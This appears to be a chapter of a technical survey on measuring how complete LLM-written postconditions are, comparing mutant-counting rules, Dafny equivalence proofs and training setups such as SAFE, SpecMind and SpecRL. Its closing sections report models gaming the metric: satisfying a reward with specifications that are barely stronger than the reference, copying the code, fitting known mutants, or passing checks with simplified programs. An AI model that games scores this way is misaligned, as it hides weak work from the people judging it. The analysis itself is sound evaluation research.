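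## How do the counting rules change which postcondition counts as strong?

Two studies can run the same mutants against the same postconditions and still reach different conclusions about which postcondition is stronger. They may differ in how they treat crashes and timeouts, whether they give partial credit, or what they average over.

### Ten mutants under six rules

Suppose we test two correct postconditions, P and Q, against the same ten mutants, one of which is equivalent to the original program. P is loose but easy to evaluate. Q describes the result almost exactly, but it reads the first element of the result without checking that there is one, so it crashes on an empty list. Part of Q is also so slow on some outputs that the check times out.

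| Verdict | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the mutant | 7 | 5 |
| Accepts a mutant that behaves wrongly | 2 | 0 |
| Accepts the equivalent mutant | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes | 0 | 2 |
| Times out | 0 | 2 |

The next table shows the scores calculated from these verdicts. Its last two columns show whether each postcondition passes under two rules, one requiring a score of at least 80% and the other requiring the postcondition to reject every counted mutant.

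| Counting rule | P | Q | Reaches 80% | Kills every counted mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections out of all ten | 0.70 | 0.50 | neither | neither |
| Leave out timeouts | 0.70 | 0.63 | neither | neither |
| Count crashes as kills | 0.70 | 0.70 | neither | neither |
| Count crashes as kills, leave out timeouts | 0.70 | 0.88 | Q | neither |
| Count crashes and timeouts as kills | 0.70 | 0.90 | Q | neither |
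| Count crashes as kills, leave out timeouts and the equivalent mutant | 0.78 | 1.00 | Q | Q |

P is clearly stronger under the first rule, and Q is perfect under the last. Lowering the pass mark to more than half would also reverse the verdict, because P would pass under every rule and Q would fail under the first.

Most of these choices appear in published work. Amaral and colleagues leave out timeouts, and Zhang and Zhai give no credit for crashes. Lahiri counts a mutant as killed whenever the verifier fails to accept it for any reason, as do Le-Cong and colleagues. Ma and colleagues use the 80% pass mark, and Lee and Heo require more than half.

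Refusing credit for crashes is the safer rule, because the missing check in Q could also make it crash on a correct result that the tests don't include. There is still a case for counting crashes as kills if the postcondition will run inside a finished program, since a crash also stops a faulty program. Leaving out timeouts assumes that those mutants would have been killed at the same rate as the others. Without that assumption, and with no credit for crashes, we know only that Q rejects between five and seven of the ten mutants.

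The all-or-nothing rule, under which a postcondition must reject every mutant, works only if equivalent mutants are removed first. These behave the same as the original program, so a correct postcondition accepts them and would fail the rule. With a pass mark of 80%, a correct postcondition can still pass if one mutant in ten is equivalent. But if all ten are faulty, a postcondition can pass while failing to reject two of them.

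### The same effect in published results

The average score of 82% that Amaral and colleagues report for Dafny specifications depends on several such choices. The table shows this score recalculated from their published totals.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the programs' scores, as published | 82% |
| All killed mutants, divided by all killed and surviving ones | 71.5% |
| The same, with timeouts counted as survivors | 71.2% |
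| The same, with timeouts counted as kills | 71.7% |
| All killed mutants, divided by all generated ones | 64.6% |

The average of 82% gives every program the same weight, while the pooled figure of 71.5% gives every mutant the same weight. Suppose one program has 10 mutants and its specification kills them all, and another has 90 mutants and its specification kills 45. The average is 75%, but the pooled figure is 55%. The pooled figure in the study is lower than the average because programs with many mutants tended to score lower. It also depends heavily on the most common kinds of change, because five of the 40 mutation operators produced 58% of the mutants.

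There were only 486 timeouts, so they hardly matter here. The 64.6% figure is the least useful of the five because it counts illegal programs, which never reached the verifier, as programs the specification failed to reject.

Equivalent mutants affect the pooled figure much more. The researchers checked a sample of 284 survivors by hand and found that 157 were equivalent. If the same share held for all survivors, removing the equivalent ones would raise the pooled figure to about 85%. This is a rough estimate, because the sample included only methods with postconditions and most survivors were in methods without them.

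The Python experiment by Endres and colleagues gives a similar spread for a single model and prompt. The table shows results for prompts that contain only the English description.

| Measure | GPT-4, base | GPT-4, simple | GPT-3.5, simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of correct postconditions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Bug-complete postconditions | 35.1% | 9.2% | 8.1% |
| Exercises with at least one bug-complete postcondition | 61.6% | 26.2% | 29.3% |
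| Exercises where the correct postconditions together are bug-complete | 62.2% | 29.3% | 33.5% |

With the base prompt, GPT-4 looks strong on the first measure and rather weak on the second. Its 35.1% is apparently a share of all its postconditions, including incorrect ones. StarChat's figure for the same prompt is 0.8%, which would be fewer than three postconditions if only correct ones were counted, but StarChat had a bug-complete postcondition on 12 exercises. If the 35.1% does cover all of GPT-4's postconditions, 63% of which were correct, then about 56% of the correct ones killed every mutant.

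With the simple prompt, GPT-3.5 leads on every measure except the one in the second row. GPT-4 leads there because 77% of its postconditions were correct, against 55% for GPT-3.5, so it had more chances to write a bug-complete one.

Combining postconditions helps most when each covers a different part of the task. For GPT-4, combining them added one exercise with the base prompt and five with the simple prompt.

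In Zhang and Zhai's benchmark of real methods, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was correct more often than GPT-5 but complete less often, in 20.7% of its attempts against GPT-5's 25.5%. The all-or-nothing rule gives no credit for attempts that were correct but incomplete, which made up 42% of Claude's attempts and 23% of GPT-5's.

With a fractional score, Claude could overtake GPT-5. If incorrect sets score zero and both models' incomplete sets kill the same average share of mutants, Claude would lead once that share exceeded about 25%. Zhang and Zhai do not report the share, so it is unclear which model would lead.

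### Why only correct postconditions get a score

A postcondition that implies another rejects everything the other rejects. Adding a clause, even a wrong one, therefore never lowers the number of kills. The extreme case is `ensures false`, which rejects every behaviour.

A slightly wrong postcondition gains less score from its mistake than a badly wrong one. For the absolute value of 3, the postcondition `result >= 0` rejects one of the four wrong results −3, 4, 2 and 0. Changing it to `result > 0` raises its score from 0.25 to 0.5 but makes it reject the right answer for x = 0. A correctness check catches this only if 0 is among the test inputs, so weak tests can inflate completeness scores as well as correctness scores.

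Excluding incorrect postconditions creates a different problem when two models are correct on different tasks. Suppose a benchmark has five easy tasks and five hard ones. Model X writes correct postconditions for all ten, scoring 1 on the easy tasks and 0.6 on the hard ones. Model Y is correct only on the easy tasks, where it scores 0.9.

| Way of averaging | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct postconditions only | 0.80 | 0.90 |
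| Incorrect postconditions count as 0 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Only tasks on which both models are correct | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Y wins under the first rule although X did better on every task.

Something similar may have happened when Zhang and Zhai gave the models only a method's comment. Of Qwen3-32B's correct sets, 46.9% were complete, the highest share of the five models, compared with 40.8% for GPT-5. But Qwen3-32B was correct in only 9.2% of attempts and GPT-5 in 43.4%, so Qwen3-32B's correct sets probably belong mostly to easy methods. Qwen3-32B produced a correct and complete set in 4.3% of all attempts, and GPT-5 did so in 17.7%.

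Counting incorrect postconditions as 0 removes this advantage, but it gives a postcondition that raises false alarms the same score as the harmless `ensures true`. The fairest test of strength is to compare models only on tasks where all of them wrote correct postconditions, although few tasks remain when one model is seldom correct. Publishing correctness and completeness separately, as Zhang and Zhai do, at least lets readers see which one produced a ranking.

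### What a perfect score leaves open

A correct postcondition can kill every mutant and still require nothing on almost all inputs. Suppose the tests for the absolute-value function use the inputs 3, −3 and 0:

```
expected = {3: 3, -3: 3, 0: 0}
assert x not in expected or result == expected[x]
```

This postcondition accepts only 3 when x = 3, but any result when x = 4. It is correct on every integer because it never rejects a right answer. It also kills every mutant that fails any of the three tests, because such a mutant returns something other than the value listed for that test.

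The same trick would work on all the EvalPlus exercises. Endres and colleagues keep a mutant only if it fails a test, so a postcondition that just lists the expected test results would score 1 for any set of mutants. For inputs not on the list, it would accept any output, as `ensures true` does.

Endres and colleagues prevent this by hiding the tests from the model. Even so, they found that models tended to write checks for single inputs until they added instructions to the prompt. The English descriptions often contain a few worked examples, and a model could list those instead. Running the mutants on new inputs would expose such a list, because its score would fall to 0 if none of the new inputs were in it. The postcondition `result >= 0` would still reject negative results.

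### Postconditions that repeat the program

A postcondition can also reach a perfect score by reimplementing the program. Zhang and Zhai give the example of a method from jsoup, a Java library for processing web pages. The method goes through the children of a page element and returns true if it finds one that is a block or has an unknown tag.

Claude's correct but incomplete set contains two conditions: the result is false if the element has no children, and the element has a child if the result is true. These conditions are equivalent, and a method that always returned false would satisfy both. GPT-5's complete set repeats the test that the loop applies to each child.

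Such repetition isn't always a fault. If a program uses a fast but complicated algorithm, a short and slow definition of the same result is a good postcondition, because a person can check the definition more easily than the algorithm. Repetition is a problem when the postcondition follows the code, because it then copies the code's mistakes.

Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of at least 100 items, but the program tests `quantity > 100`. A model given this program writes a postcondition with the same limit. A mutation tool then changes `>` to `>=`, which happens to repair the program. The copied postcondition rejects the repaired program for an order of exactly 100 items and is credited with a kill. A postcondition with the right limit fails the correctness check because the original program violates it.

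A benchmark can avoid this by checking its reference implementations carefully, but a programmer who wants to find bugs in new code has no such reference.

### Proving that specification and program are equivalent

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) replaces the mutants with two proofs in Dafny. The first is ordinary verification, which shows that the program meets the specification. The second shows that the specification allows only what the program returns. A specification and program pass only if Dafny completes both proofs.

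Their example for the second proof is a method `Max` that returns the larger of two integers but has only the postcondition `max >= a`. The check looks like this (rewritten, comments added):

```
method CheckMax(a: int, b: int) {
  var y: int := *;   // y can be any integer
  assume y >= a;     // that the postcondition accepts
  var r := Max(a, b);
  assert r == y;
}
```

The assertion fails. If a is 1 and b is 2, for instance, y could be 5.

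Since Dafny relies only on the postcondition of `Max` here, both `r` and `y` are simply values that the postcondition accepts. For a postcondition φ, the second proof therefore amounts to

φ(i, y) ∧ φ(i, y′) ⇒ y = y′ for every allowed input i,

which means that the postcondition accepts at most one output for each input. The first proof shows that it accepts the program's output. Unlike a completeness score, this result covers all allowed inputs and does not depend on anyone's choice of wrong behaviours. A list of expected test results would fail, because it accepts many outputs for inputs outside the list.

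The method is too strict for tasks with several right answers. In the shared-elements task, the program returns [4, 5], but the user would also accept [5, 4]. The table compares the method with a completeness score for this task, using the wrong results [4], [ ], [4, 4] and [6].

| Postcondition | Correct? | Completeness score | Can it pass both proofs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ensures true` | yes | 0 | no |
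| GPT-4's version | yes | 0.5 | no |
| Repaired version | yes | 1 | no |
| Repaired version that also fixes the order | no, rejects [5, 4] | 1 | yes |

The only postcondition that can pass is the one that is wrong for this user.

### What the two proofs found in older benchmarks

When Zeng and colleagues applied the check to three existing Dafny collections, 76.22% of examples passed in MBPP-DFY, 61.29% in CloverBench and 43.09% in DafnyBench. Among the serious failures, one MBPP-DFY specification for recognising perfect squares accepted "false" for every number, including 9. Another, for deciding whether one list occurs inside a second, had `true` where the name of the result belonged, which made the postcondition vacuous. The program verified even though its last line always set the result to false.

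Other failures are harder to call defects. One method searches for the first odd number and returns a flag and a position. Its specification allowed any position when there is no odd number, so the researchers required the position to equal the array's length in that case. This rules out a program that returns −1 instead, although a caller who sees the flag has no reason to read the position. The researchers also faulted the specification of a method that swaps an array's first and last elements, because it didn't state that the array keeps its length. But a Dafny array can never change its length, so this failure seems to come from how the check represents the changed array.

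The yes-or-no result does not show how serious a failure is. Zeng and colleagues attribute the failure of one specification, for the elements that occur in only one of two arrays, to its not specifying the order of the elements. However, the postcondition as printed also accepts an empty list for every input, the same flaw as in GPT-4's shared-elements specification.

### Results on new problems, and what the proofs miss

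The benchmark contains 2,389 problems. Of these, 2,174 come from the programming website LeetCode, and a language model generated the other 215 by combining topics such as graph theory and sorting. Models also wrote the specifications, which could not use recursive definitions, so that they would not reveal the implementation. Only 161 of the detailed specifications passed the equivalence check.

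Zeng and colleagues then asked models from 2025 to write both a program and a specification for the invented problems, with four attempts each. GPT-5 did best but produced an equivalent pair for only 2.65% of the problems. Claude Sonnet 4 solved none of them, although it had solved 75.81% of CloverBench.

GPT-5's few successes often used a simplified program that did not match the description. The two proofs cannot detect this, because they compare the specification with the model's own program. For example, a method that always returns 0 passes with the postcondition `result == 0`. The proofs also cover only the inputs that the precondition allows, so a model could make both proofs easier by excluding difficult inputs.

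A second step therefore compares the specification with the original request. Grok 4 translates the specification back into English without seeing the request, and Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the two descriptions match. In one example, the task was to count the valid ways to arrange n players in a tournament. The model's program instead returned 2^(n − 1), the number of possible outcomes of a fixed tournament. The specification required exactly that number, so it was equivalent to the wrong program. The program had also passed 85% of the model-written tests for the task.

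Claude correctly gave this pair 5 points out of 100, but the explanation printed in the paper is about revenues at a ski resort, not a tournament. Either the paper prints the wrong reply or the judge compared the wrong texts. In a separate trial of the translation step, Claude judged 82.98% of Grok's translations to be faithful, so this second step is much less certain than the proofs.

Zeng and colleagues claim that the equivalence check has no false positives, which is true for the allowed inputs if Dafny's proofs are sound. The check does have false negatives. For example, Dafny could not complete the proof when a specification required every value in a list of queries to be a valid position, but it succeeded when the researchers stated the same requirement for each numbered entry of the list. The 2.65% therefore reflects both how exact a model's specifications are and how well it writes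 programs and specifications that Dafny can prove.

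## What happens when the score is used to select or train a model's specifications?

A completeness score that only grades finished postconditions has no effect on how a model writes them. But researchers also use the score to choose training data, to tell a model whether to revise its answer, and to reward a model during training. Each of these uses puts more pressure on the score than the one before, because the model's output depends more on which mutants the researchers chose.

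For the absolute-value function, `result >= 0` gets a perfect score if all the mutants contain sign errors. A filter would then keep this weak postcondition, a model revising its answer to raise the score would stop there, and a model rewarded for rejecting mutants would learn to write others like it. A reported improvement is therefore more convincing if it was also measured with something other than the mutants that guided it.

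### Filtering training data for Verus proofs

Lahiri describes how SAFE uses correctness and completeness scores to filter training data for Verus. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2024) built SAFE, presented in *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution*, to train a model to write proofs. At the time, GitHub had fewer than 500 Rust files verified with Verus, too few to train on.

SAFE starts from 45,395 small functions without specifications. GPT-4o rewrites them in the part of Rust that Verus supports and drafts the first specifications. Specifications that pass a filter become training data for DeepSeekCoder, an openly available model, which then writes the next batch. This cycle repeats until the number of accepted specifications stops growing. A second cycle trains a model to write proofs for the accepted specifications, and Verus checks which proofs are valid.

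The filter applies Lahiri's method for Dafny to Verus. It keeps a specification that accepts at least 80% of the expected outputs and rejects at least 60% of the randomly altered ones.

Both thresholds are deliberately lenient. The first is below 100% because a GPT model wrote some of the tests and may have made mistakes. The second is low because the specifications serve as exercises, and complete ones would probably be too hard to prove at first. Very weak specifications are useless as exercises, however. For example, Verus can prove without help that a binary search returns a position of at least 0, so a model learns nothing from proving it.

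GPT-4's shared-elements specification, which scored 0.6 with Lahiri's alterations, would barely pass the threshold. That is acceptable for practising proofs, since the proof still needs loop invariants, but the same threshold would be a poor choice for teaching a model to write complete specifications.

The process produced 19,017 specifications and 9,706 verified functions. On VerusBench, where people wrote the specifications, the trained model proved 43.2% of the tasks directly, compared with 11.5% for GPT-4o. When it could also repair its failed proofs, it reached 79.1%. The 3.6-fold improvement Lahiri reports matches the paper's headline comparison of 52.5% against 14.4%.

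Verus checks the proofs against human-written specifications, so these gains don't depend on altered outputs. But the gains are in how well the model proves a given specification, so they aren't evidence that the filter improved the specifications that models write.

### Revising a postcondition until it kills enough mutants

In SpecMind, the system by Le and colleagues, the score influences a postcondition while the model is still writing it. The model receives a Python function and its description. In each turn, it either tries out an assertion or submits one as a solution. It then receives feedback on whether the assertion held on all the tests and whether it killed all the mutants. Earlier attempts and their results stay in the prompt.

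SpecMind keeps the submission with the highest completeness score. The loop runs until the model stops it, for example after reaching a completeness threshold, or until the model has used up its attempts. Le and colleagues tried thresholds of 50%, 70% and 90%, and limits of 4, 8 and 12 attempts.

They compared this with two simpler procedures. In one, the model submits a solution every turn and gets feedback. In the other, it repeatedly answers the original one-shot prompt, without feedback, until an answer reaches the threshold. The table shows the results for Llama 4 Scout with a threshold of 90% and up to 12 attempts.

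| Procedure | Average attempts | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 73.3% | 36.0% |
| Independent attempts | 10.3 | 84.9% | 52.6% |
| Submission in every turn, with feedback | 6.2 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Trying out assertions before submitting | 7.2 | 99.4% | 89.6% |

Independent attempts raise completeness by 17 points, although the model receives no feedback between them, because the same mutants are used both to choose among its answers and to score the chosen one. Feedback adds another 33 to 37 points. Trying out assertions before submitting helps only when there are enough attempts. With a limit of four, it reached 71.6%, compared with 76.4% for submitting in every turn.

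One exercise asks for the largest number in a list that occurs at least as often as its own value, or −1 if there is none. When the model submitted a postcondition in every turn, its postconditions kept beginning with "the result is −1 or", so they accepted a program that always returns −1. The model did not fix this in twelve attempts. When it could try out assertions first, it abandoned that pattern in the fifth attempt and found a complete postcondition.

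For 23 of 159 exercises, twelve attempts were not enough to reach the 90% threshold. Le and colleagues then showed the model a randomly chosen surviving mutant and allowed four more attempts. Average completeness on these exercises rose from 56.2% to 85.1%.

A model could raise its score here by killing only the mutants it has seen, but this is unlikely to explain most of the 29-point gain. The exercises have a median of 55 mutants, so killing four seen mutants would typically add about 7 points. The postconditions probably also killed many mutants the model had not seen, but these came from the same collection as the ones it had.

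In a separate experiment, Le and colleagues drew 384 random pairs from FixEval, a collection of wrong and correct submissions to programming contests. To decide whether a bug was caught, they used the same rule as Endres and colleagues had for Defects4J. With up to ten attempts, SpecMind caught 39.6% of the bugs, compared with 38.0% for submitting in every turn and 27.9% for independent attempts.

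This is better evidence than the EvalPlus score because people wrote the faulty programs. However, the model may not have been tested only on unseen faults, because the description of the experiment is unclear about what completeness feedback it received. SpecMind outperformed independent attempts by a factor of 1.4 here and 1.7 on EvalPlus. The EvalPlus mutants may therefore exaggerate the benefit, although the gap could also come from differences between the two sets of problems.

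### Feedback that removes the surviving programs

Surviving mutants helped SpecMind with its hardest exercises, so a model that can find them on request would be useful. In *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, Agrawal (2026) tested how feedback affects this search in Verus.

He weakened the postconditions of 12 functions from contest problems to be sure that each specification had a gap. For five functions, he removed or relaxed one requirement, such as that the answer be the largest possible, and left another meaningful one in place. For the other seven, he removed everything the postcondition required of the output. In the shared-elements task, the equivalent would be to replace `<==>` with `==>` and ask the model for a program such as the one that always returns an empty list.

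The model received the description, the weakened specification and eight examples of wrong changes. It had to return a short Rust expression that verifies but gives wrong answers. The expression counted as evidence of a gap only if it met four conditions:

- Verus accepts it under the weakened specification.
- Verus no longer accepts it once the missing requirement is back.
- It compiles and runs.
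- It gives a wrong answer on at least one official test.

The last condition excludes programs that Verus rejects only because of a broken proof.

For each kind of feedback, four models each made three tries at each of the 12 tasks, for a total of 144 tries. A try consisted of three calls to the model, from which the test system selected one candidate.

| What the model received before the second and third calls | Successful tries |
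|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier calls | 85 (59.0%) |
| Its previous candidate, with every result given as "not evaluated" | 71 (49.3%) |
| Its previous candidate, with results from the compiler, Verus and the tests | 39 (27.1%) |
| Its previous candidate, with a request to assess it | 34 (23.6%) |

Real results cut the success rate by more than half, although the prompt still asked for a wrong program. This is probably because models treat a failed test as an error to fix. If the model repairs the program that returns an empty list, the new program still verifies under the weak specification but no longer reveals the specification's gap. Agrawal's experiment establishes the drop but does not show what happens inside the models.

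Judging by the comparison with empty feedback, about 22 of the 32 lost points are due to the content of the results, and the rest to building on an earlier candidate instead of starting over. A single call without feedback succeeded in 26.4% of tries. The feedback procedure begins with the same kind of call, so its two further calls gained almost nothing.

Syntax errors explain only a small part of the difference. They were more common with feedback, but the gap was still 27 points after automatic syntax repair. The difference was in the same direction for all four models and 11 of the 12 tasks.

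Agrawal therefore recommends saving the wrong program first and then using it to repair the specification, which he calls phase separation. To test the repairs, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote three implementations for each of 16 tasks under several versions of the specification. The table shows how many of the 48 implementations met the original, unweakened specification.

| Specification given to the model | Successful implementations |
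|---|---|
| Weakened | 14 |
| Repaired with a program found with feedback | 30 |
| Repaired with a program found without feedback, then saved | 39 |
| Original | 44 |

The model did not see the original specification while it repaired the weakened one, so this result shows that the repair did more than reject the program the model was shown. The comparison between the two repaired versions is harder to interpret because, for three tasks, the search with feedback had found at most one program that met all four conditions, and the repair used the best available candidate even if it did not meet them all.

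The effect did not appear outside Verus. In Dafny, the strongest models succeeded almost every time, and a Qwen model did slightly better with feedback, succeeding in 23 of 24 cases against 21. In Lean, results were also slightly better with feedback, at 14 of 48 against 12. The effect may be specific to short Rust expressions. In practice, there is also no deleted requirement to restore, so someone needs another way to confirm that a surviving program is wrong.

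### Rejected outputs as a reward

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the completeness score to train a model by reinforcement learning. The model tries many answers, and training changes it to make the highly rewarded ones more likely.

The model receives a finished Dafny program without its specification and proof annotations, and has to write both. The program is the standard of correctness, and the method covers only programs that always give the same output for the same input.

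Before training, SpecRL prepares a fixed set of wrong outputs for each program:

1. DeepSeek-V3 proposes inputs, normally five, and SpecRL runs the program to obtain the outputs.
2. DeepSeek-V3 proposes three wrong outputs for each input, such as values that are off by one, choosing ones that a weak specification might accept.
3. GPT-5.1 looks for weaknesses that these cases miss. If it finds any, the first two steps run again with its suggestions.

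After the removal of duplicates and faulty tests, the training programs have 11.6 wrong outputs each on average.

To evaluate a specification on these cases, SpecRL turns it into a predicate that a computer can run. For a method with input x, output y, preconditions R1 and R2, and postconditions E1 and E2, the predicate is:

```
predicate SpecCheck(x: int, y: int)
{ (R1 && R2) ==> (E1 && E2) }
```

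As with compiled Verus checks, this approach excludes some specifications, such as those with unbounded quantifiers. Huang and colleagues also tried using the verifier for these checks, but it was eight times slower on average across ten programs, which would leave expensive hardware idle during training.

Their main example is a method `Max` that returns the largest element of an array of natural numbers, or −1 if the array is empty. A weak specification for it is:

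```
requires a.Length > 0
ensures forall k ::
  0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
```

A stronger one drops the precondition and requires the result to come from the array:

```
ensures a.Length > 0 ==> m in a[..]
ensures forall k ::
  0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
```

| Input | Right output | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 (the sum) | accepts | rejects |
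| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [ ] | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

The weak specification scores 1/4 and the stronger one scores 3/4. Both accept 99 for the empty array. The weak one does so because its precondition excludes that input, and the stronger one because neither of its clauses restricts the result in that case. Adding `ensures a.Length == 0 ==> m == -1` to the stronger specification makes it reject this last wrong output as well.

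The reward has four parts: 0.05 if the answer contains Dafny code, 0.15 if the code compiles, 0.30 if the program verifies, and 0.50 times the share of wrong outputs rejected. An answer earns each part only if it has passed the earlier stages. With suitable loop invariants, the weak specification earns 0.625, the stronger one 0.875 and the complete one 1.

For each program, SpecRL samples eight answers and compares their rewards:

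advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Suppose four answers contain the weak specification and four contain the stronger one. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.125, so the advantage is −1 for the weak specification and 1 for the stronger one, and training favours the stronger one. If the reward depended only on verification, all eight answers would earn 0.5 and training would favour neither.

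An answer scores zero if it alters the program, adds unproved assumptions, or contains a vacuous condition such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. Without the rule against vacuous conditions, `ensures true` would score 0.5 for verifying, while a serious attempt whose proof failed would score only 0.2.

### Results on programs outside the training set

Huang and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 4,389 programs. Each had already learned Dafny by imitating examples. They compared SpecRL with the models before this training and with a reward based on an earlier system, ReForm. The ReForm-style reward gives the final 0.50 only if Dafny proves that the new specification implies the dataset's reference specification.

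The main test set contains 232 longer programs adapted from programming contests. The table shows the largest model's results with eight attempts per program. The numbers of programs are calculated from the published percentages.

| Training | Programs verified | Completeness | Programs whose specification implies the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26 (11.2%) | 21.4% | 15 (6.5%) |
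| ReForm-style reward | 33 (14.2%) | 20.0% | 18 (7.8%) |
| SpecRL | 39 (16.8%) | 27.0% | 21 (9.1%) |

The completeness gain shows that the training carries over to new programs, but not whether it carries over to new kinds of error, because the same procedure produced the wrong outputs for both training and testing.

The completeness column is also hard to interpret. With a single attempt, SpecRL verified 10.4% of the programs but had a completeness of 24.3%, so the average can't count unverified specifications as 0. It apparently includes specifications that failed to verify, and some of these may wrongly reject the program's own outputs.

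The last column provides a separate check, since SpecRL's reward does not use the reference specifications. With a single attempt, SpecRL scored 5.9%, compared with 2.9% for imitation only and 3.0% for the ReForm-style reward, even though the ReForm-style reward was based on this measure. This is the best evidence that the specifications themselves improved, but with eight attempts the gain over imitation is only six programs.

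The larger number of verified programs may be another sign of better specifications, since a stronger postcondition can make a method's callers provable. However, verification also directly increased both rewards.

Gains were smaller on a second test set, the 107 longest suitable programs from DafnyBench. With a single attempt, verification rose from 22.4% to 26.4% and completeness from 13.8% to 16.5%. Results for the ReForm-style reward fell between these figures on both measures.

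### Raising the score without describing the task better

When Huang and colleagues removed verification from the reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it learned to write specifications that rejected more, and completeness rose from 22.2% to 29.4%. But fewer programs could be proved to meet their specifications than before reinforcement learning. Some of these failures may only have been due to missing invariants, while others may have come from specifications that rejected correct outputs.

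A model can also do just enough to satisfy the reward. One method in the study searches a list for an item with a given name and returns whether it found one. The reference specification requires only that such an item exists if the result is `true`. It therefore accepts `false` for every list, and it rejects only two of the eight wrong outputs.

The model trained with the ReForm-style reward added a condition that the result must be true if the first item has the right name. The resulting postcondition implies the reference postcondition, so it earned the full reward, but it still accepts `false` when the matching item is further down the list. It rejects five of the eight wrong outputs. SpecRL's model wrote the condition for every position, and its postcondition rejects all eight.

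A completeness threshold can have a similar effect, depending on the procedure. Le and colleagues lowered theirs from 90% to 50%. With up to 12 attempts, completeness fell from 85.8% to 75.0% when the model submitted in every turn, but only from 89.6% to 86.4% when it tried out assertions first.

Restating the code is another way to raise the score, and SpecMind provides an example. One exercise asks how many carrots a rabbit has eaten in total and how many are left, given the number already eaten, the number it still needs and the number in stock. The model's final postcondition was equivalent to this (reformatted):

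```
assert (
  (need <= remaining and return_value ==
    [number + need, remaining - need])
  or (need > remaining and return_value ==
    [number + remaining, 0])
)
```

This postcondition calculates the answer the same way as the code in the model's prompt, but the rule is so simple that any complete postcondition would look much the same.

SpecRL goes further, because it explicitly aims to describe the code. If `Max` wrongly returned 0 for an empty array, a specification requiring −1 would fail to verify, while one requiring 0 could earn the full reward. The study reports no such case, but its reward rules allow it.

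A model may also learn to fit the known mutants, but this has not been shown. SpecRL's model never sees the wrong outputs, but it trains on the same programs 20 times and could learn which requirements earn a reward for each. The gains on new programs suggest that it learned more than that. It could still have become good at excluding the errors DeepSeek-V3 tends to propose while neglecting others. Lahiri argues that altered outputs should reflect the mistakes people and AI systems naturally make. Scoring SpecRL's specifications against real wrong submissions, as Le and colleagues did for SpecMind, would directly test whether they miss such mistakes.
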